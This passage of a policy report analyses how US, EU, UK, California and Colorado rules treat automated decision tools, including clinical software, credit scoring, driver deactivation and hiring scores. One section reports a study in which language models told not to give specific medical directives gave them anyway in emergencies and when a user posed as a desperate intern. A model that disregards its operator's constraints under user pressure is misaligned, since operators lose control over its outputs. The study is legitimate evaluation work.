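The FDA says that products analyzing images and signals have been devices for many years. That history explains the first criterion better than any theory of deference. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software and disagree with it, but a doctor cannot inspect a genetic sequence in the same way. The criterion covers both, so it is a poor guide to whether a professional can check the output. But it is much easier to apply before sale than the fourth criterion, because a developer knows whether its product processes scans.

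The exemption's other condition is that the recommendations go only to health professionals. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their caregivers remains a device, such as a calculator that helps a person with diabetes choose an insulin dose. This condition fits independent review quite well, since most patients lack the training to judge a treatment recommendation, even when shown the supporting studies. Under separate policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software.

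These cruder conditions make the deference test easier to apply because they settle many cases before anyone has to decide whether a doctor can review a recommendation, and they limit that question to a narrow group of products with trained users. A general AI law that borrowed only the fourth criterion would lose both advantages.

### Intended reliance and actual reliance

The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, and the FDA judges this mainly from the software and its labeling. The agency does not ask how often doctors follow the advice or open the supporting studies. Software whose design and labeling allow doctors to check its recommendations can remain exempt even if a hospital's doctors accept every one within seconds.

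Developers also make the first judgment about whether their product is a device. They can ask the FDA, but a company that believes its product meets the four criteria can start selling it without asking. The guidance says that developers may "in some cases" need to test how people use the software. When asked in March what such testing should show, FDA officials said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request information if a product's status were in doubt.

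That is a serious weakness because the rule relies on disclosure, which may not reduce deference. The experiments on explanations and cited sources suggest that both can make wrong advice more persuasive, and the FDA's recommendations would give doctors more of them. The FDA also recommends that developers put the most important information first and avoid overload, which should help, but nobody has to show that it does.

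A developer could easily test this directly by giving doctors a set of cases that included some wrong recommendations. Half the doctors would see the full disclosures and the other half only the recommendations, and the developer would compare how often each group followed the wrong ones. If disclosure cut that rate from 60 to 40 percent, a trial with about 100 responses to wrong recommendations in each group would probably detect the difference. The trial would need somewhat more responses if they all came from a few doctors. A disclosure that made no difference would be poor evidence that the software enabled independent review.

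One reasonable defense of the FDA's approach is that a rule based on actual reliance could make an exempt product unlawful because a customer cut its staff. This supports judging the product before sale, which a usability test does. It doesn't justify accepting without evidence the developer's account of how people will use the software.

### Does the FDA read the exemption too narrowly?

Developers have mostly complained of the opposite problem. In 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The four criteria do not mention urgency or require software to offer more than one option. A colleague who suggests one drug has still made a recommendation, so it is hard to see why software that does the same has not. Regulation can also lead to deaths if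 it delays a useful warning about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The reply on urgency is convincing because Congress required that software enable a professional to review the basis of its recommendations, and review takes time. Errors are also hardest to catch in urgent warnings. A false sepsis alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment, and the absence of an alarm may reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked the patient again.

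The FDA's position on single recommendations is weaker. The agency argues that a specific output directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it, but a doctor can reject a single suggestion if she understands its basis, and the fourth criterion already addresses whether she can. The 2026 policy gives the industry much of what it wanted in practice but keeps the disputed interpretation. A company could challenge that interpretation in court, and its chances have improved since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

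The boundary is still disputed. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition.

### The international scale and the EU's Rule 11

Other regulators grade medical software by its role in a decision and don't exempt software because doctors can check its output. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a widely used scale that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information. Software can inform clinical management by setting out options, drive it by guiding the next test or treatment, or diagnose or treat, meaning someone will act on the output immediately or soon. The resulting categories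 run from I, the lowest, to IV.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has a similar provision called Rule 11. Software intended to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. EU guidance from 2019 suggests how the two systems correspond:

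| Patient's condition | Diagnoses or treats | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

On the international scale, deference roughly increases as software moves from informing to diagnosing or treating, since a doctor is likely to add less of her own judgment at each step. But neither system lowers a product's category because its reasoning is easy to check. Rule 11 is closer to an influence test with a very low threshold. If software provides information meant for use in a treatment decision, it is at least in class IIa, and an outside body must assess it before sale.

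The difference is clearest for software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. The FDA lists such software among its examples of what can be exempt. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software is a medical device if it checks an individual patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. A developer could therefore sell the same program freely to American hospitals but would need an outside assessment to sell it in Europe.

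The European approach avoids the doubtful assumption that disclosure leads to checking. But it makes simple, transparent tools more expensive and gives developers less reason to explain their products, because a good explanation does not change a product's class. The American rule rewards transparency, but it would be better if it also required evidence that transparency leads to checking.

### Language models as unregulated clinical support

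Intended use matters most for general-purpose language models. Their developers usually state that the models are not for medical advice, so the FDA does not regulate them as devices, even though doctors use them for it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, participants described using the models for second opinions. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That may be true of this doctor, but the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert also believed they would not act on such an alert alone.

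*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep language models within the exemption. The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Each model received a prompt explaining that it was not an authorized device and must therefore support professionals without giving specific directives, especially in an emergency. The researchers asked for advice first on preventive care and then on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran five medical scenarios five times each, then repeated everything with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

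| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that resembled the output of a regulated device, for example by naming a specific diagnosis or treatment. The models followed the rules in non-urgent cases, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, the 48 examples made no overall difference.

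Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which seems too generous. The suggestions they list from Llama-3 include aspirin for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard emergency treatment for an allergic reaction or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain.

The experiment tested only two models in five invented scenarios, so it cannot show how often this happens in practice, and newer models may follow such instructions better. It also measured what the models wrote, not whether doctors deferred to it. But it exposes a difficulty that better models will not remove, because the most helpful answer in an emergency is often a direct instruction, which the exemption excludes. To always stay exempt, a model would have to withhold the advice to give naloxone, the standard antidote, to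 someone dying of an opioid overdose.

The 2026 guidance relaxes the rule for single recommendations but not for urgent ones, so the emergency answers would still count against a product sold for clinical use. Otherwise, the FDA has left the exemption open to language models. Officials said in March that software using one can meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables professionals to review the basis of its recommendations. A model might do this by citing clinical guidelines. Writing out its reasoning is less likely to be enough on its own, because the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

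Weissman and colleagues suggest better methods of constraining models to an approved purpose, or a new kind of authorization for general decision support that is not tied to one disease. They also want regulators to consider bystanders, who are neither professionals nor patients but may need instructions in an emergency. A general authorization would suit the technology better than the present system, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to establish safety across so many uses. European regulators face a similar problem. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the models' general capabilities conflict with risk management under EU device law.

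Products that openly give medical advice to patients have to take the regulated route. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, the FDA cleared diabetes software from UpDoc in December 2025, and the company describes it as the first cleared software to use language models that communicate with patients. However, MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc's software, which hospitals were piloting in June, was not yet on general sale.

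### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes grading their risk on two scales. The first is how severe the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output. The second is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of this second scale: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

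The paper treats direction as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. This account of how software produces deference is more realistic than the decision-support rule, which gives great weight to whether the output is a list.

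The two approaches are not fully consistent. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper borrows the idea of independent review, for instance in its question about whether patients can judge an output as well as professionals can. But the paper uses a cardiovascular risk score as an example of information that does not direct anyone, while the January guidance treats such a score as a specific output that fails the third criterion.

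The paper changes nothing for now, as the FDA presents it only as a basis for discussion. The FDA also does not say whether the paper's ideas would need new legislation. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore remain outside the system however directive it becomes.

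The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales. Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the agency to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Their request is in tension with the Cures Act, which exempts software because a professional can check it. If doctors say they cannot properly evaluate these tools, there is reason to doubt that disclosure alone enables independent review.

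The FDA is also considering more monitoring after sale, including repeated benchmark tests and reviews of sample cases by clinicians. These would show whether the software still gives good answers, but not whether doctors notice when it doesn't. Another idea in the paper, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, could help with that. The software would run in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. If the developer recorded what doctors decided during that period, it would have a baseline to compare with the agreement rate after launch, provided that the patients and staff stayed much the same.

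## Laws triggered by the absence of meaningful human involvement

The American exemption for medical software depends on whether a doctor could check the advice. Privacy laws in the EU, the UK and California depend instead on whether a person took a real part in the decision. Under this human-involvement test, the law covers a company only when it makes a decision without such involvement. All three laws can apply to automated processing by any method, so the spreadsheet, the trained model and the language model in the hiring example have the same status. The laws differ in how much a reviewer has to do and in what a company owes applicants if its reviewers do too little.

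### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts automated decisions in Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, lists three conditions:

- There is a decision about an individual.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects or affects the person to a similarly significant degree.

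Recital 71 of the regulation gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and electronic recruiting without human intervention. Article 22 prohibits a decision that meets all three conditions unless an exception applies. As the National Law Review explains, the exceptions include the person's consent and necessity for a contract. A company that relies on either must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

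The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, notes that the word "solely" in Article 22 had long been a concern. Read literally, it would let a company avoid the article by having a recruiter click "confirm" on every rejection. Regulators reject that reading. The Dutch data protection authority holds that a rubber stamp does not qualify as human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. But regulators' guidance does not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice first ruled on the scope of Article 22 more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

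### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused a loan to someone known in the case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank itself decides whether to lend.

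The Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score as well as the final yes or no. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Court relied on the referring German court's account that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. It concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

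The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to explain its scores. The bank would have that duty but would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the person who was refused the loan could not get an explanation from either of them.

This reasoning makes actual deference part of the test. The formal question is still whether a machine alone produced the decision. But no person helps calculate an automated score, so once a score can count as a decision, it always meets the "solely" condition. The result then depends on how heavily the company using the score relies on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* similarly notes that even if bank employees were involved, they followed SCHUFA's scores for almost all credit decisions.

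The ruling also makes the credit agency, not just the lender, responsible for complying with Article 22, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. By the same logic, the vendor of a hiring tool makes automated decisions about applicants if it calculates their scores and employers follow those scores closely enough. This protects applicants when only the vendor understands the score, but it also makes the vendor's legal position depend on how its customers use the score.

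The practical argument is weaker if the company wrote the scoring formula itself, because the company then makes the decision and knows how the score works. A court could still treat the score as a decision, or it could just examine whether the recruiter did anything.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score. It did not need to measure SCHUFA's influence because it took the facts from the German court. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often low scores and refusals occur together, which is a kind of agreement rate and cannot by itself show deference.

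The rate is one-sided, however, which makes it more useful than an overall rate. Suppose 800 of the company's 1,000 applicants score below a pass mark, and the recruiter rejects 792 of them and interviews 8. Of the 200 above the mark, she interviews 120 and rejects 80.

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Rejected | Recruiter departs from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the pass mark | 800 | 8 | 792 | 1% |
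| Above the pass mark | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 128 | 872 | 8.8% |

An overall override rate of nearly 9 percent suggests that the recruiter uses her judgment, and she does for applicants above the mark. For the 800 below it, a low score almost always leads to rejection, which is the pattern the Court described. A regulator applying *SCHUFA* should therefore calculate separate override rates for applicants above and below the mark.

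This pattern is also harder to interpret in hiring than in lending. The recruiter rejects 87 percent of all applicants, so she would have rejected about 87 percent of the low scorers even if she had never seen the scores and her choices were unrelated to them. If she and the tool were both good at spotting weak candidates, she would have rejected a higher share of the low scorers, still without seeing the scores. Near-certain refusal after a low score is much stronger evidence of reliance at a bank that approves most applications.

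### The Uber fine

The Dutch authority fined Uber, which has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, €824,990,000 in a decision dated August 17, 2026. This is the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the authority's finding that Uber "made fully automated decisions about drivers". Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for possible fraud or low customer reviews, and the deactivation became permanent if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

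*Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped it. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU, according to *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL.

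According to the authority, the software deactivated the accounts itself. If so, this was an easier case than *SCHUFA*, because nobody had to work out how closely a reviewer followed the software's advice. But Uber disputes the decision. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company will appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

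The legal status of these decisions could depend heavily on when the reviews took place. If an employee examined the evidence before Uber deactivated an account, the decision may not have been solely automated. If the review came only after a driver complained, it was a remedy for an automated decision that had already cost the driver money. Article 22 often requires such a remedy when it permits automated decisions, so offering one can hardly prove that the original decision was not automated.

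A remedy that people must request also helps only those who know about it. PPC Land reports that in a survey published by the Dutch authority in 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving individuals a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

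The change may never happen. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states leaves it out. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the GDPR amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament on July 16, 2026. The Commission's version kept the word "solely", so it would have changed what companies may do with automated decisions more than which decisions count as automated.

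### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D took its place on February 5, 2026, and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The statute itself now makes clear that a decision can be solely automated even if a person took part, as long as that person contributed nothing meaningful.

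The statute does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes scoring people automatically. This gives a court a reason to examine how much the score influenced the decision. Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful.

On March 31, 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) for consultation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person's involvement in recruitment decisions must be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority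 to change it.

Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO also proposes to define "decision" broadly, covering a conclusion or outcome. On that reading, a score below the pass mark might itself be a decision, much as in *SCHUFA*. British courts may consider that ruling but need not follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

The new articles also allow a company that fails the test to make most solely automated decisions if it provides safeguards, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations* quotes the ICO as calling this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

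This arrangement may reward token involvement. If an employer admits that its tool rejects applicants automatically, each of them can ask for a person to review the decision. If the employer has a recruiter glance at each file and persuades the regulator that this is meaningful involvement, none of them can use these safeguards. An applicant may then be worse off with a nominal reviewer than with none. This risk has some basis in practice, since ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

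In one respect, though, the British reform weakens the incentive to pretend that a human reviews decisions. Under the old Article 22, an employer that admitted to fully automated rejections might have been breaking the law. Now it can keep the system if it provides safeguards. An employer that expects few applicants to complain may find providing them easier than faking human review, which an inspector could expose by asking for the logs.

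### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) set out what a reviewer has to do. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. A company substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three requirements for involvement. The reviewer must:

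1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyze the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. hold enough authority to act on that analysis, whether by making the decision or by changing it.

If a reviewer fails any of the three requirements, the decision counts as one made without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. An employer can document a reviewer's knowledge and authority with a training record and a job description, but it is harder to document that the reviewer analyzed each applicant's information.

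The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the rules on July 24, 2025. They took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Companies have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the ADMT requirements, which apply only when a company uses ADMT for a significant decision, such as one about hiring, lending or housing.

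The employment law firm Littler notes that the ADMT rules can cover an algorithm that simply screens out applicants who lack a certification. It adds that an employer can keep any tool, however sophisticated, outside them by ensuring meaningful human involvement.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which responds to public comments, helps show how much review the agency expects. Some businesses wanted the test to depend on whether a reviewer was equipped to analyze outputs when appropriate, instead of requiring review of each result. They also wanted to change "relevant" information to "necessary" information. The agency declined both changes, though it said a reviewer need not analyze "all" information. Other commenters feared automation bias and asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that this was unnecessary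 because analyzing an output includes devoting the time and resources it needs.

That reply could matter in enforcement. If reading an application properly takes five minutes, a company whose recruiter approves a thousand scores in six hours, or about twenty seconds each, would struggle to argue that she analyzed the files. However, the rules set no minimum time, and the reply is only the agency's explanation of what they mean.

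### How California narrowed its definition

The agency originally proposed much wider coverage. Its *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (November 2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning a person uses its output as a "key factor". The proposal's example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. That version would have covered the hiring tool even if the recruiter was diligent, provided she gave the score enough weight.

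In May 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" and dropped the key-factor test. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the agency wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. Jennifer Urban, who chaired the agency's board, said the revisions favored business more than the board had asked for in April. "We've really cut to the bone," she said, according to IAPP's *CPPA board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit*.

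The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates that 5,233 firms will have to comply with the final ADMT rules, or 10 percent of the 52,326 businesses that its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts as affected by the whole package of regulations. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the ADMT changes were expected to cut businesses' costs by 83 percent compared with the earlier draft.

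The 10 percent figure is uncertain because the agency based it on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT and does not cite a survey. The true number depends on how many companies have reviewers who meet the three requirements, which few outsiders can observe. If many reviewers don't meet them, the rules cover more firms than the agency expects, even if those firms never comply.

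Critics told the agency that the new wording would let companies escape coverage with minimal or even "glancing" human involvement, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring tools. They suggested covering systems that assist human decisions, or systems whose outputs people rely on heavily. The second option would have been a test of actual deference, similar to the one in *SCHUFA*. The agency rejected both, saying that a company cannot "self-certify out of coverage" if it is really using ADMT.

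The agency is right that a false claim of human involvement does not change a company's legal duties. But the critics also pointed out that a recruiter can satisfy all three requirements and still follow the score in almost every case. The final definition probably leaves that recruiter's tool outside the ADMT rules. The agency could have chosen a wider test, as Colorado has. When another commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, it replied that the statute contains no such limit.

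The agency expects the ADMT requirements to cost about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $8,600 a year for each covered firm, not counting risk assessments. At $50 an hour, 83 hours of reading costs about $4,200, so an employer with more than about two thousand applicants a year might pay less to comply than to avoid the rules by having a recruiter read every file. Pretending to read the files costs less than either option, as long as nobody checks.

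### The hiring tool under all three laws

If the recruiter understands the score, reads each application, forms her own view and rejects the tool's advice when she disagrees, the tool generally falls outside all three laws' rules on automated decisions. If she just confirms each score within seconds, all three laws' rules apply, even if her title, training and formal authority are the same.

The laws differ most over a recruiter with strong automation bias, who reads every file carefully but still follows the score.

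| Law | Diligent recruiter | Nominal reviewer | Reads every file but always follows the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *SCHUFA* | Outside, unless a court treats the score itself as the decision | Covered | Probably covered, at least if a vendor supplies the score |
| UK Article 22A | Outside | Covered | Unclear |
| California ADMT rules | Outside | Covered | Probably outside |

This recruiter seems to meet California's test for human involvement, because she knows how to use the output, analyzes the file and has authority to change the result. A regulator could argue that she does not base the decision on her analysis, but it would have to show what she was thinking. British law leaves more room for argument, because a court could find that her involvement is not meaningful if it never affects the outcome. Under *SCHUFA*, how strongly she draws on the score matters more than how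 carefully she reads the file.

The consequences for the employer with a nominal reviewer also vary. In the EU, the employer breaks the law unless it can rely on an exception. In the UK, it can usually continue if it provides the safeguards. In California, it must assess the risks, notify applicants before using the tool and, on request, explain how the tool processed their information and how the employer used the result.

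California also normally requires a company to let people opt out of ADMT, but employers can avoid this for hiring decisions if the tool works for their purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The November 2024 draft would have required employers to evaluate the tool and adopt policies and training to ensure it met both conditions. The agency removed those requirements, along with a duty to notify people after an adverse decision. A company can also avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, who must meet requirements much like those in the definition.

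However carefully a recruiter reads the files she receives, she is not involved in rejecting applicants whose files she never sees. In the earlier example, suppose the company sends her only the 200 applications above the pass mark and rejects the other 800 automatically. Businesses asked California's agency to exempt "search term software" that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused because the rules would apply if a company used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. By the same reasoning, the company in the example has rejected 800 people without human involvement.

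## Laws triggered by influence on a decision

An influence test covers a system when its output affects a decision by more than a set degree, even if a person makes the decision. It would cover a hiring tool if a recruiter reads every file but still follows the tool's score each time, whereas California's privacy rules probably do not cover that tool. Colorado has written the most detailed influence test, in a law that applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The EU, Canada and Australia also use influence to set the scope of their rules, but with different thresholds.

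### Colorado's two-part test

In 2024, Colorado passed what Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops the old requirements to assess a system's impact, adopt a risk management policy and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining requirements are mostly to inform people. An employer must give notice that it uses a tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within thirty days of the rejection.

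Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* starts with a very broad definition. ADMT is technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The law's duties apply only when someone uses ADMT to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan, insurance or public benefits. An output does this if it meets two conditions:

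1. It is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one.
2. It affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

The second condition is ambiguous. Suppose the tool gives a low score to an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway. On a strict reading, the score did not affect the outcome. On a broader reading, it did. The broader reading fits the statute better, because the statute lists scoring as a way of affecting an outcome and includes changes to how a person decides as well as to what she decides. It is also easier to apply, since an employer rarely knows what its recruiter would have done without the score.

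Colorado's law also covers more organizations than California's rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

Enforcement may be limited, however. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

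### Spreadsheets, summaries and hospitals

Colorado's law depends on the type of technology as well as its influence on a decision. The definition of ADMT excludes certain technologies, including calculators, databases and spell-checkers. It also excludes spreadsheets, but only if they "require human analysis" and use no machine learning, foundation models or large language models.

This exclusion again separates the three versions of the hiring tool. The trained model and the language model are ADMT, and the law applies if their scores influence the recruiter. The spreadsheet's status depends on whether it requires human analysis. If the company automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, the spreadsheet clearly doesn't require human analysis. If a recruiter has to look at the scores and choose, the company can argue that it does, even if she follows every score. A recruiter who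 gives the same weight to the same score could therefore be using regulated technology with one version of the tool and unregulated technology with another. California's exemption for spreadsheets avoids this result because it depends on whether the spreadsheet replaces human decision-making.

Business groups want a wider exclusion. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that the law should not cover tools that apply cutoffs set by people, because such tools exercise no discretion of their own. A fixed cutoff is easier to explain and challenge than a trained model, but the person who chose it still exercised discretion, once for all applicants and without seeing the applicants rejected under it.

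The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or present information "for human review of administrative processing". Mayer Brown paraphrases this as human review *or* administrative processing, which may be what the drafters meant. As enacted, the phrase seems too narrow to include a summary of a résumé, because choosing whom to interview is more than administrative processing. A separate exclusion covers summaries for human review if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exclusion is generous for language models, because a recruiter may reject an applicant whose summary leaves out her most relevant job, even if the system produced no score.

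Colorado's law covers health care, but most of it does not apply to hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy statute, except when they make employment decisions. These organizations must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must do somewhat more if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance. Decision support that the FDA does not regulate because doctors can check it will therefore usually fall outside Colorado's rules too.

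### What counts as more than trivial

The statute lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. On August 11, 2026, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two standards set out in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

| | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | its impact is only trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
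| If other factors mattered more | that alone does not make the output de minimis | the output may be de minimis, if those factors were independent of it and mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that rebuts the presumption | the reviewer recorded a judgment first, never saw the output or decided against it | the reviewer studied substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

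Under both standards, the department would presume influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. An output used to screen what the decision-maker saw would also count as reviewed.

The choice of standard matters most when a score is one factor among several. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that weights an automated score the same as each interviewer's score. Suppose four interviewers each give an applicant 70, the tool gives her 40, and the pass mark is 65. Her average is 64, so she fails, although every interviewer would have passed her. Under the first standard, this is clearly material influence. Under the second, the employer could argue that the interviews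 mattered significantly more, since they made up four-fifths of the total. A test that compares the weight of each factor will miss close cases like this one, where a factor with a small weight decides the outcome.

The department chose the second standard in an interim draft on October 6. Crenshaw supported this choice but objected to the presumption, arguing that a trained reviewer who agrees with the tool on independent grounds would trigger it, so it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The criticism is partly right. In the worked example of 100 applicants, the recruiter agreed with the tool on 80 before seeing any of its recommendations. But a presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer is likely the only party with any, because a rejected applicant cannot find out whether anyone opened her file.

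The second standard also brings Colorado much closer to California. To rebut the presumption, an employer has to show roughly the review that California requires for human involvement. Colorado adds that the other information must support the outcome, and it puts the burden of proof on the employer.

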